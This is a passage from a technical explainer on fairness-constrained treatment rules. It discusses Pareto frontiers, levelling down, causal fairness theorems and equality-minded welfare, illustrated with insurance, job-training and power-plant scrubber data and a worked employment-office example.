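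Bian and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first covers 18,276 Belgian motor-insurance customers, 28% of them women. The treatment is classification as high or low risk, the value is the company's revenue, and the outcome they compare between men and women is the customer's welfare. The second covers 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme for North American students, and the outcome is whether they later worked in a start-up. The best rule for the programme would have admitted everyone, so Bian and colleagues limited admissions to the original number, 179.

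| Rule | Insurance: value | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ | Training: value | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Fair treatment only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Fair outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Both, by weighted sums | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Both, by Tchebycheff | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

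On the insurance data, the Tchebycheff rule removed most of both disparities, and the weighted-sum rule left much more inequality in outcomes at the same value. The Tchebycheff rule's value was 0.78 lower than the unconstrained rule's. Bian and colleagues describe the two values as similar, but the other fair rules lost little more, between 0.79 and 0.96. In the table, pursuing both kinds of fairness lowered the value no more than pursuing one. The disparity in outcomes is partly artificial, because the data contain no premiums and Bian and colleagues simulated them with an adjustment for gender.

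The training results look better than they are. With yes-or-no decisions, a $\Delta_1$ of 0.68 means that changing the recorded gender would reverse the decision for 68% of applicants. The Tchebycheff rule cut this to 9% and lost only one point of value, equivalent to about three start-up workers among the 335. Yet the fair-treatment rule scores better on both measures of fairness, with 0.00 against 0.09 on one and 0.02 against 0.06 on the other. By these estimates, the Tchebycheff rule is outside the Pareto fairness set and must have been selected because of the slack. For the insurance data, Bian and colleagues set the slack at $2\sqrt{\log n/n}$, which for 335 people would be 0.26, larger than either of the rule's scores. In a sample this small, the procedure in effect trades fairness for value after all. When Bian and colleagues used counterfactual versions of the scores, weighted sums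 did almost as well as Tchebycheff.

### When a limit holds only in the sample

All these methods limit the estimated disparity, which can differ from the true one. A rule that only just meets a limit in the sample will break it in the population about half the time. Searching over many rules makes a violation more likely, because the search tends to select rules whose disparity the sample understates.

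Suppose the employment office pilots a rule on 1,000 people, 600 from A and 400 from B, and measures the gap in job rates. With job rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 3.2 percentage points. To be 95% sure that A's true lead is below 10 points, the office needs a measured lead of no more than 4.7. At one job lost per point, this safety margin loses about 5 jobs. If only 40 of the 1,000 people belonged to B, the standard error would be 8.1 points, and the office would need B to lead by 3 points in the sample to be equally sure. Limits on treatment rates are less risky, since the office can correct any drift as it assigns places.

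In 2019 Metevier and colleagues built a limit on disparity into an algorithm called RobinHood. The user specifies the limit and an acceptable probability of breaking it, say 5%. RobinHood uses one part of the data to search for a promising rule and the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the rule's disparity. If the bound exceeds the limit, it returns no rule. The guarantee holds for finite samples and for many definitions of fairness, but with small groups the bound is wide, and a rule can pass only if its estimated disparity is well below the limit.

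Guo and colleagues compared RobinHood with their own algorithm on three datasets that they converted into treatment problems. One dataset has 1,876 people and four possible choices, one of which is right for each person. With a limit of 0.03 on the gap between groups, RobinHood's rules were right 12% to 20% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right 25% of the time and would have treated the groups equally. Guo and colleagues' rules were right 49% to 52% of the time.

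Their algorithm offers no such guarantee, though. On new data, its average gap exceeded the limit in 6 of 15 comparisons, once reaching 0.058 against a limit of 0.03. RobinHood's average gap exceeded the limit in 5 of the 15, although such violations should be rare if its guarantee applies. Guo and colleagues describe only RobinHood's search, so they may have left out the final test.

Other work bounds how far a learned rule falls short of the best fair one. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, October 2023) still listed such bounds as an open problem for constrained rules that assign treatment probabilistically. *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning* derives bounds for general constraints, and these bounds are tighter when the estimates are less noisy. It covers institutions that can only recommend a treatment,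 where a fairness limit may have to apply to the people who take it up rather than those offered it.

Kock and Preinerstorfer give an explicit bound for their penalised objective. With $K$ treatments, $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible records and $|\mathcal{S}|$ groups, expected regret is at most

$$22\,\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{X}|\log K}{n}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{n}}, \qquad \eta = \max_{x,s}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{\sqrt{P(T=t \mid x,s)}}\;\times\;\sum_{s}\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_s}},$$

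plus any error in solving the optimisation. The first factor of $\eta$ grows when overlap is thin, and the second grows when a group is small. With two groups, the second factor is 2.8 if they are equal in size and 11 if one of them makes up 1% of the population. To keep the main term of the bound the same, the analyst would need about 15 times as much data.

The bound is also very conservative. For the employment office, with two types, two groups and past training assigned by coin toss, the sample must exceed about 47,000 people before the bound falls below 1, the largest possible regret.

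## Can a fairness constraint leave every group worse off?

An office can equalise two groups' gains by training nobody, since both gains are then zero. The methods described so far avoid this when a better rule also meets the constraint, because they look for the fair rule with the highest welfare. But sometimes even the best fair rule lowers one group's gain without raising the other's, which is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies the term to algorithms whose designers make them perform worse for the better-off group solely to reduce a disparity, with no direct benefit to anyone else.

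In the employment office, levelling down depends on whether there are places to spare. With 400 places, a place that one group loses goes to someone in the other. With 1,000 places, the office could train everybody, which would create 120 extra jobs in group A and 90 in group B, a slightly larger gain per head in B. If the office had to equalise average gains, it would have to turn away members of B, which already has the lower job rate, until the group had only 80 extra jobs, and nobody in A would be better off. Requiring equal final job rates would instead reduce jobs in A without adding any in B.

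### The Pareto frontier

A rule is on the Pareto frontier if no other permitted rule gives one group more without giving the other less. If the office gives all 400 places to A, it trains 300 high types and 100 low types, which creates 100 jobs in A and none in B, or (100, 0). Moving the 100 low types' places to the high types in B takes 10 jobs from A and adds 30 in B, which gives the best unconstrained rule, at (90, 30). Each further place moved takes 0.30 of a job from A and adds 0.20 of a job in B, until B has all 400 places at (0, 90). The frontier consists of the two straight lines that join these three points.

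| Rule | Extra jobs in A | Extra jobs in B | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unconstrained rule | 90 | 30 | Yes |
| Equal treatment rates, using the group | 72 | 42 | Yes |
| Equal average gains | 67.5 | 45 | Yes |
| Equal final job rates | 7.5 | 85 | Yes |
| Blind lottery | 48 | 36 | No |
| Train nobody | 0 | 0 | No |

The constraints on treatment rates, gains and final job rates change only how many places each group gets. The office still fills each group's places in order of gain, so each group gets as many jobs as its places allow. If the office must equalise treatment rates without using group membership, the best it can do is the lottery, which ignores gains. The lottery leaves both groups worse off than the group-aware rule with equal treatment rates, with 24 fewer jobs in A and 6 fewer in B.

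However, the frontier depends on which rules are permitted. If the law forbids the office to use group membership, training only high types is best for A, at (90, 30), and training only low types is best for B, at (20, 40). The lottery lies on the line between these points, so no blind rule is better for both groups. Compared with the best unconstrained rule, which is also blind, the lottery leaves A with 42 fewer jobs and B with 6 more. This is close to levelling down, but does not qualify because B gains.

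### Choosing the least unfair rule on the frontier

Most methods look for the most beneficial rule among the fair ones. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, instead look for the fairest rule on the Pareto frontier. They have social and health programmes in mind, and appeal to the medical principle "first do no harm", under which a health ministry should not worsen everyone's health to make it more equal.

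Let $W_A(\pi)$ and $W_B(\pi)$ be the groups' average gains under a rule $\pi$. Viviano and Bradic find the frontier by maximising the weighted sum

$$\alpha\, W_B(\pi) + (1-\alpha)\, W_A(\pi)$$

for every weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Ordinary welfare maximisation corresponds to one particular weight, B's share of the population, which is 0.4 in the example. The best unconstrained rule remains the best for any $\alpha$ between about 0.18 and 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all the rules on the line from (90, 30) to (0, 90) tie, and above it B gets every place. Nobody has to defend a particular weight to the public, because the choice of the least unfair rule determines it.

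Weighted sums can reach every point on the frontier if the office can mix rules by lottery, as it can here. With yes-or-no eligibility scores, they can miss some points, for the same reason they missed the compromise rule in the discussion of Bian and colleagues' method. Randomised rules can also enlarge the frontier, as Viviano and Bradic found in their data. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) makes a similar case for randomising when affected people's interests conflict.

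With real data, the method has four steps:

1. Estimate each group's gain under any candidate rule, using doubly robust scores.
2. Choose about $\sqrt{n}$ evenly spaced weights $\alpha_j$, where $n$ is the sample size.
3. For each weight, find the highest weighted sum that any permitted rule achieves in the sample, $\bar W_j$.
4. Among the rules that come within $\lambda/\sqrt{n}$ of $\bar W_j$ for at least one weight, choose the one with the lowest estimated unfairness.

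The last step is an integer program, meaning an optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Write $\hat U(\pi)$ for the estimated unfairness. The program is

$$\min_{\pi,\,u}\; \hat U(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_j\big[\alpha_j \hat W_B(\pi) + (1-\alpha_j)\hat W_A(\pi)\big] \ge u_j \bar W_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt n}\;\text{ for all } j, \qquad \sum_j u_j \ge 1.$$

Each $u_j$ equals 0 or 1. When it is 0, the condition for the corresponding weight reduces to $0 \ge -\lambda/\sqrt n$, which is always true. When it is 1, the rule must be nearly optimal for that weight. The final condition requires at least one $u_j$ to equal 1. Other variables record whom the rule treats, and the program is quadratic because they are multiplied by the $u_j$. It can be made linear by adding about $n\sqrt n$ binary variables, some 6,000 for a sample of 335 people. Standard software can handle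 either version, though Viviano and Bradic had to limit the search time in their application.

The slack $\lambda/\sqrt n$ allows for estimation error, as in Bian and colleagues' method. Viviano and Bradic prove that if $\lambda$ is large enough, the rules that pass include the whole true frontier with high probability. More flexible classes of rules need a larger $\lambda$. The slack also lets some slightly wasteful rules pass, but it shrinks as the sample grows.

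They also bound the regret, which here is the excess unfairness of the chosen rule over the least unfair rule on the true frontier. With probability at least $1-2\gamma$,

$$U(\hat\pi) - \min_{\pi \in \text{frontier}} U(\pi) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\gamma)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $v$ is again the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the class. Regret therefore falls at a rate of one over the square root of the sample size, as it does for welfare in Kitagawa and Tetenov's method. The bound covers gaps in treatment rates and in average gains. For blind rules and gaps in treatment rates, Viviano and Bradic show that no method can guarantee a faster rate. Regret can fall more slowly for a counterfactual measure, which requires the analyst to predict, for instance, how women would fare if they had the characteristics typical of men.

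In the employment office with 400 places, minimising the absolute gap in treatment rates leads to (72, 42), the same rule as an ordinary constraint. With 1,000 places, the frontier is the single point (120, 90), so the office trains everybody and accepts whatever inequality remains. The method therefore rules out levelling down, but it doesn't limit how much total welfare falls along the frontier. One of Viviano and Bradic's measures is the advantaged group's treatment rate minus the disadvantaged group's, without the absolute value, so a rule counts as fairer the more it favours the disadvantaged group, even beyond equality. By this measure, the office should give all 400 places to B, which would create 90 jobs instead of 120.

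### Evidence from an entrepreneurship programme

Viviano and Bradic applied the method to the same 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme that Bian and colleagues studied. About 90 of them (26%) were women. The rules could admit at most 150 applicants, and the outcome was again later work in a start-up. In the first specification, the rules used the applicants' years to graduation, entrepreneurial experience, subject, school rank and the region of the start-up. The last column below is an average weighted by the numbers of women and men.

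| Rule | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, may use gender | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.300 |
| Highest total, gender hidden | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| Gender hidden, and women must gain at least as much as men | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.283 |
| On the frontier, with the smallest gap in admission rates | 0.433 | 0.208 | 0.268 |

Hiding gender from the rule lowers women's gain by almost 9 percentage points and raises men's by about 1. Also requiring women to gain at least as much as men restores half of the women's loss. The two restrictions are meant to protect women, but together they leave both women and men worse off than under the unrestricted rule, which is the outcome Viviano and Bradic warn about.

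The evidence is thin, though. The differences from the unrestricted rule amount to about four women and two men. Even a simple proportion among 90 women has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the women's loss of 4.5. Viviano and Bradic also set the slack almost to zero in this application, so the estimated frontier includes almost no allowance for sampling error.

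The pattern also did not recur in their second specification, where the rules used only an interviewer's score and school rank. The unrestricted rule gave women 0.351 and men 0.235. Hiding gender gave women 0.307 and men 0.238, with or without the extra requirement, so men did very slightly better than under the unrestricted rule. In simulations based on the same data, Viviano and Bradic's rules gave women more and men less than rules that maximised welfare under a fairness constraint, so neither kind was better for both groups.

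The rule in the last row of the table is on the frontier, but it shifts so much from men to women that its overall success rate is lower than that of the rule that left both groups worse off. A decision-maker who cares about the total might well prefer the latter, even though it is off the frontier.

### Why causal constraints are usually wasteful

A more general result concerns causal definitions of fairness, such as principal fairness and counterfactual fairness. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that rules meeting these definitions are almost always Pareto-dominated, which means that another feasible rule is better by everyone's standards. "Everyone" here refers to a family of decision-makers. In the paper's main example, they run a college and value an applicant with characteristics $x$ at

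$$u(x) = r(x) + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ belongs to the target group}],$$

where $r(x)$ is the chance that the applicant would graduate if admitted and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the value placed on diversity. The decision-makers agree about everything except $\lambda$.

The proof starts from the fact that an efficient rule must have a cut-off for each group. Once the number of places is fixed, the only remaining choice is how to divide them between the groups, and principal fairness imposes several conditions on that choice. In the employment office, equal treatment of the people who would find a job only with training requires about 212 places for A and 188 for B. But under this efficient rule, 35% of the people in A who would find a job anyway are trained, compared with 47% in B, which violates the condition that they also be treated equally.

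If training never keeps anyone from getting a job, the office can meet all the conditions of principal fairness only by giving everybody the same chance of a place. This is the lottery at (48, 36), which is worse for both groups than equal treatment rates. With different numbers, an efficient rule could have satisfied all the conditions by coincidence. The theorem's "almost always" means that such coincidences have probability zero if one draws the population at random from a continuous range of possibilities.

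Counterfactual fairness can also lead to a lottery, for a different reason. If the applicant with the highest chance of admission had belonged to the other group, she might have had any of the possible test scores. Counterfactual fairness requires her average chance across those scores to equal her actual chance. Since no chance is higher than hers, the average can match it only if everyone in the other group has that same chance. The same argument in reverse extends this to her own group. In the paper's simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the counterfactually fair college had to admit at random, regardless of test scores or race.

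These results require decision-makers to agree on who is worth admitting at all and on the ranking within each group. The values $u(x)$ must also vary continuously, without large numbers of people tied. The employment office, with its four types, does not meet this condition. The argument for a lottery also requires that the score a person would have had in the other group be unpredictable. If being a man would have lowered every woman's score by exactly nine points, as it would have lowered Nancy's in Bian and colleagues' example, then cut-offs nine points apart would be counterfactually fair.

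Counterfactual predictive parity is a partial exception. It requires only that, among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same in every group. Rules that meet this requirement can be efficient, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that they are not when the target group has a lower average graduation rate and applicants' chances of graduating follow a distribution from a certain common family.

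A rule that is dominated on the number of graduates and the number of target-group members admitted does not necessarily leave every group worse off. If the number of places is fixed, an alternative that admits more of one group must admit fewer of the other, whose members may reasonably object. In the employment office, the rule at (100, 0) is on the frontier for group welfare because no other rule gives A as much, but all decision-makers who value both jobs and diversity would prefer (90, 30). A dominated rule leaves both groups worse off when it also assigns places without regard to gains within each group, as the lottery does.

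Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) find in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that non-causal definitions of fairness also typically lead to dominated rules. An earlier version by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) gives a practical example of harm to a protected group. Women typically commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar criminal histories, so a gender-neutral risk score overstates women's risk and can lead to harsher decisions. For this reason, Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions use separate risk assessment tools for women.

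### Replies to the theorem

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, defends counterfactual fairness, which he helped to invent, against other critics, but part of his defence applies here. The definition filters the information a prediction may use, and Silva writes that anyone who expects it to deliver Pareto optimality has "seriously misunderstood it". A college can predict applicants' grades in a counterfactually fair way and then add other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background, when it decides whom to admit.

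This is a reasonable point about predictions, but once the college uses applicants' backgrounds to meet a minimum intake, its decisions may no longer be counterfactually fair, even if its predictions are. Silva thus largely concedes that counterfactual fairness is a poor constraint on the final allocation, which the theorem is about.

Silva also shows that no experiment can determine whether group membership shifts everyone's score by the same amount or by an amount that varies between people. The difference matters because a varying shift can force a lottery where a constant one would permit sensible cut-offs. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, which seems plausible, but nobody can check this directly.

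*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) accepts that counterfactual fairness can force a decision-maker to ignore useful information, and treats fairness as a property of the utility function instead. This points to a limit of the theorem, which takes the decision-makers' values as given. If a college's graduation rates are low for one group because it supports those students badly, a rule that maximises graduations will penalise that group for the college's failure, so the rule can be efficient and still unfair.

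It may also help to find out which part of a causal constraint causes the harm. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) divides the loss in predictive performance among the causal paths that a designer blocks. It finds fairness and utility "almost always in tension" on real data, but a designer who knows the loss from blocking each path can decide which ones are worth blocking.

### Scrubbers on power plants

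In the employment office, each place goes to a member of one group, but many public measures affect several groups at once. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (Kim, Nethery and colleagues, 2026) extends Viviano and Bradic's method to one such measure, the choice of which American coal-fired power plants should get scrubbers, devices that remove at least 90% of a plant's sulphur dioxide. Wind carries the pollution, so a scrubber on one plant can save lives in rich and poor communities far away.

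The data cover 459 plants and the health records of 2,213,471 people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, in 35,036 postal areas in 2005. An atmospheric model estimates how much of each plant's pollution reaches each area. Kim and colleagues measured poverty by the share of an area's Medicare members who also qualify for Medicaid, the scheme for people with low incomes, and put the poorest quarter of areas in a high-poverty group. Under various budgets, they looked for the plan on the Pareto frontier with the smallest difference between the groups' reductions in mortality. Scrubbers for all 459 plants would cost about 49 billion dollars.

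About 99% of the possible installations would reduce deaths, but low-poverty areas would benefit more. The plans that maximised total benefit widened this gap. The fair plans kept it small but gave smaller benefits, particularly to low-poverty areas. Starting from no scrubbers, the method found no fair plan with 10% of the full budget. It needed at least 12%, which is enough to pay for the scrubbers that existed in 2005. If those scrubbers had to stay, the method could not add to them fairly until the budget reached 30%.

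Kim and colleagues then asked how much more money a fair plan would need to avoid lowering the low-poverty group's benefit. A fair plan needed 30% of the full budget to match what that group would get from the benefit-maximising plan at 20%, and 60% to match what it would get at 50%. Each additional 10% is nearly 5 billion dollars, though the true extra amount may be smaller because they tried budgets only at 10% intervals. Even with the extra money, these plans left a larger disparity than the fair plans that allowed the low-poverty group to lose, and a substantially larger one in the second case.

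Kim and colleagues conclude that "fairness comes at a price" and remark that reaching fairness means treating less. But if nearly every scrubber helps both groups, leaving money unspent would deprive both, which is hard to reconcile with a true Pareto frontier. The slack in the method may have let some wasteful plans through. Kim and colleagues don't give margins of error for the fair plans. They also assume that each plan's cost is known and that the effect on mortality is proportional to the pollution removed, so the budget figures are best read as rough.

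### Reasons to accept a loss

Not everyone agrees that a fair rule has to be on the Pareto frontier. Bearth and colleagues accept that a group may lose welfare for the sake of fairness. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes two ways to understand a constraint. It can be a rule of thumb for reaching good outcomes, in which case it has failed if everyone ends up worse off. It can also be an end in itself, like a citizen's right to equal treatment by the state, in which case a loss of measured welfare doesn't show that it is wrong. The paper's concern is that people who impose constraints rarely say which they mean or acknowledge that the constraint may reduce welfare.

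The frontier also doesn't show what happens within groups. A rule counts as better for both groups if it raises each group's average, even if it leaves many members worse off. The group-aware rule that equalises treatment rates creates more jobs than the lottery in both A and B. But the lottery gives every job-seeker a 40% chance of a place, while the group-aware rule gives low types no chance in A and a 20% chance in B. The 400 high types do better under the group-aware rule and the 600 low types do worse, so most job-seekers would be right to prefer the lottery.

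The law can require a constraint even when it leaves every group worse off. An American employer barred from using separate test cut-offs for racial groups, for example, cannot adopt them even if they would help both groups. Viviano and Bradic allow for this by including binding legal requirements in the definition of the permitted class and looking for the frontier within it. They object to constraints that a decision-maker adopts voluntarily without checking whether anyone benefits.

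## What if the aim is to help those who are worst off?

Equalising averages between groups can leave the poorest members of every group no better off. An institution that cares more about helping these people than about equality between groups can change its measure of welfare so that gains to the worst off count for more, or it can treat the people who would be worst off without treatment.

### Giving low outcomes more weight

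Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice*, replace the average outcome with a weighted average in which people count for more the lower they rank. Let $F_\pi^{-1}(t)$ be the outcome at rank $t$ under the rule $\pi$, so that $F_\pi^{-1}(0.5)$ is the median. Equality-minded welfare is

$$W_\omega(\pi) = \int_0^1 \omega(t)\,F_\pi^{-1}(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{for example with} \quad \omega_k(t) = (k-1)(1-t)^{k-2}.$$

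With $k=2$, everyone has the same weight, so welfare is the ordinary average. With $k=3$, the weight falls steadily from 2 for the worst-off person to 0 for the best-off, and welfare equals the average multiplied by one minus the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. Larger values of $k$ put more of the weight on those who are worst off.

Suppose one person earns $10,000 and another earns $30,000. The average is $20,000. With $k=3$, the poorer person gets three-quarters of the weight, so welfare is $15,000, the same as if both earned $15,000. With $k=6$, welfare is $10,625. When $k$ is above 2, any transfer from a richer person to a poorer one that leaves their ranks unchanged raises welfare.

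If only the average matters and places are plentiful, an analyst can decide for each kind of person separately. Under equality-minded welfare, the decisions can't be made separately, because treating one kind of person changes the ranks, and therefore the weights, of others. Kitagawa and Tetenov's method reweights the sample to estimate the distribution of outcomes a rule would produce, then applies the rank-based weights to that distribution. Regret still shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{v/n}$, the same rate as when only the average matters.

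The two criteria agree when there are enough places and the treatment improves the whole distribution of outcomes for every kind of person. They can differ when places are short, or when a treatment raises the average but makes outcomes more unequal.

Kitagawa and Tetenov tried the method on 9,223 people from the Job Training Partnership Act experiment, with linear rules based on education and earlier earnings. The figures below are in dollars over 30 months.

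| Rule | Average | Welfare, $k=3$ | Welfare, $k=6$ | Share treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 16,487 | 7,423 | 1,786 | 100% |
| Maximise the average | 16,670 | 7,528 | 1,820 | 96% |
| Maximise welfare with $k=3$ | 16,489 | 7,537 | 1,839 | 78% |
| Maximise welfare with $k=6$ | 16,154 | 7,405 | 1,852 | 51% |

The equality-minded rules treat fewer people and concentrate on those with the lowest earlier earnings. But switching from the second rule to the third lowers average earnings by $181 and raises welfare by only $9 on the scale that the third rule maximises, a gain that could easily be due to chance. When Kitagawa and Tetenov compared quadrant rules, the one with $k=3$ raised earnings mainly between the 40th and 80th percentiles, rather than at the bottom, and lowered them in the top fifth.

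These results assume that the applicants are the whole society. A government that cares about national inequality would have to include everyone else's income in the ranking, and most applicants would then rank near the bottom.

### Averaging over the worst-off fraction

Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, average outcomes over the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of people and give no weight to anyone above it:

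$$W_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_\pi^{-1}(t)\,dt.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes the single worst outcome, so it applies to individuals the same idea that max-min fairness applies to groups.

The people who make up the worst-off fraction can change with the rule, which complicates the search for the best one. Fan and colleagues use an equivalent formula:

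$$W_\alpha(\pi) = \max_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(Y(\pi)-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where $Y(\pi)$ is a person's outcome under the rule. For a given cut-off $\eta$, only shortfalls below it count. An analyst can estimate these shortfalls with doubly robust scores and search for the rule and the cut-off together. A small $\alpha$ makes the estimate less stable, since only a small part of the sample lies in the tail.

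The measure also protects any group that makes up at least a quarter of the population, even if nobody recorded the characteristic that defines the group. The worst-off quarter has the lowest average of any quarter of the population, so the average of such a group can't fall below $W_{0.25}$, although the average of a smaller group can.

$W_\alpha$ gives everyone in the worst-off fraction the same weight. Taking $100 from the poorest person and giving it to someone just below the cut-off therefore leaves $W_\alpha$ unchanged but would lower Kitagawa and Tetenov's measure.

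Fan and colleagues used the same job-training data and the same kind of linear rule. The table gives average earnings in dollars.

| Rule chosen to help | Worst-off quarter | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The worst-off quarter | 531 | 15,773 |
| The worst-off 30% | 525 | 16,093 |
| The worst-off half | 495 | 16,266 |
| Everyone | 453 | 16,673 |

The rule that maximises the overall average gives the worst-off quarter 14.6% less than that quarter could get. The rule that is best for the worst-off quarter lowers the overall average by only 5.4%. Fan and colleagues conclude that policymakers who want more equality should focus on a small worst-off fraction of the population, such as 25% or 30%.

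The percentages make this trade-off look better than it is because the worst-off quarter earns so little to begin with. In dollars, the rule raises that quarter's average by $78 over 30 months but lowers the overall average by $900, so the average person in the other three-quarters loses about $1,230. The $78 may also be too high. In a simulated population modelled on these data, samples of 10,000 people overstated the best attainable result for the worst-off quarter by $44 on average, probably because a search for the best rule tends to pick rules whose estimates are too high by chance. A rule aimed at the worst-off 30% instead recovers $320 of the $900 loss and lowers the worst-off quarter's average by only $6.

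### A floor under a low quantile

Fang, Wang and Wang, in *Fairness-Oriented Learning for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, keep the average as the objective and add a guarantee for the lower tail. The guarantee, as *Optimal Transport Learning* (2025) summarises it, is a floor under a quantile of the outcomes:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[Y(\pi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_\pi^{-1}(r) \ge q.$$

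With $r = 0.1$ and $q$ equal to $500, at most a tenth of people may earn less than $500. Officials can explain this floor easily, and it does not lower the average if the rule with the highest average already meets it. But the constraint does not limit how far below $500 those people can fall. The optimisation is also nonconvex, so a search can stop at a rule that is better than all similar rules but not the best overall.

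### Outcomes or prospects?

None of these criteria would change the employment office's decision if the office applied them to final outcomes. Each job-seeker ends up either with a job or without one, so the overall job rate describes the whole distribution. Equality-minded welfare with $k=3$, for instance, is the square of the job rate. No rule can score higher than the one that produces the most jobs, so the office would still train the 400 high types.

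The decision can change if the office instead treats each person's *chance* of a job as the outcome. Without training, everyone in A has a 50% chance and everyone in B has a 30% chance. The table compares the best unconstrained rule with a rule that gives every place to group B.

| Measure of job-seekers' chances | Train the 400 high types | Train all of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 54% | 51% |
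| Equality-minded welfare, $k=3$ | 43.2% | 50.1% |
| Average of the worst-off 40% | 35% | 50% |
| 10th percentile | 30% | 50% |

Giving all the places to group B is better on every measure except the average. It creates 90 extra jobs instead of 120, but the job rate is 50% in A and 52.5% in B, so the group that started 20 points behind ends up slightly ahead. No job-seeker has less than a 50% chance of getting a job.

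A floor on the 10th percentile is less demanding. If the floor is 50%, the office must leave fewer than 100 people with a 30% chance. It would train all the high types in B, just over 200 of the low types there, and just under 100 high types in A, which would yield about 100 jobs. Nearly 100 low types in B would still have only a 30% chance, and the floor gives the office no reason to help them.

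Whether to consider outcomes or prospects is partly a moral question. A low type in B who happens to find a job without training had poor prospects but a good outcome. An office that cares about outcomes has no reason to regret leaving this person untrained, while one that cares about prospects might.

### Who gains and who loses

The criteria based on final outcomes compare distributions and do not track individuals. Kitagawa and Tetenov state that their measure stays the same if people swap outcomes. The worst-off fraction and the quantiles would not change either if a programme raised one person's earnings from $10,000 to $30,000 and lowered another's from $30,000 to $10,000.

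Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, discuss a hypothetical treatment that reduces deaths by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms no women, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21%. They argue that women should get the treatment first if there is not enough for everyone.

Scauda and colleagues therefore limit harm to individuals. Let $Z$ be the treatment that a person gets under the current policy and $Z'$ the one they would get under a new policy. The aim is to

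$$\text{maximise}\;\; \mathbb{E}[Y(Z')] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{Y(Z)-Y(Z'),\,0\}\big] \le H.$$

Since data can't show how many people a treatment harms, the constraint uses the largest amount of harm consistent with them, which is what the outer maximum stands for. Suppose that a share $p_0$ of some kind of people find work under the current treatment and a larger share $p_1$ under the best one. At most $\min(p_0, 1-p_1)$ of them can have been harmed, because a harmed person must have been going to find work before and must fail to find it now. Dividing the gain by this worst case gives a priority score:

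$$\Lambda = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{\min(p_0,\,1-p_1)}.$$

The best policy goes down the list from the highest score until it reaches the limit on harm. Scauda and colleagues call this a lexical ordering. They use "leapfrogging" to mean that anyone whose treatment changes moves straight to the best treatment for their kind, skipping second-best ones. This structure holds for any binary outcome and, under further assumptions, for other outcomes.

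In the employment office, where nobody has training to begin with, the scores are as follows.

| Group and type | Gain | Largest possible share harmed | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| B, high | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| B, low | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| A, low | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

If the office accepts a worst case in which training keeps 60 people from finding a job, it trains the 300 high types in A and nobody in B. All 90 extra jobs go to the group that was already better off. The office trains high types in A first because 80% of them find work after training, so training could have harmed at most 20%.

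A limit on harm does not favour the worst off. Scauda and colleagues note a formal similarity to Rawls's principle of strict priority for the least advantaged, but their order depends on benefit relative to possible harm. Harm is also measured against the current policy. If the office had always trained only members of A, moving training places to B could count as harming A's members, and a strict limit would preserve A's advantage.

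### Need and gain

Many institutions rank people by need instead of redefining welfare. Need here means a low expected outcome without treatment, $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid X=x]$. The alternative is to rank people by gain, $\tau(x)$. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, a 2022 paper by Haushofer and co-authors on cash transfers in Kenya, contrasts the two approaches (cited in Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). Programmes often judge deprivation by a proxy means test, which predicts how poor a household is from things an official can easily see, such as a thatched roof. To target impact, a programme has to estimate how much the money would change each household's situation.

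The two rankings coincide if treatment prevents the same share $\rho$ of bad outcomes for everyone. For a binary outcome, the gain is then

$$\tau(x) = \rho\,\big(1 - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid X=x]\big),$$

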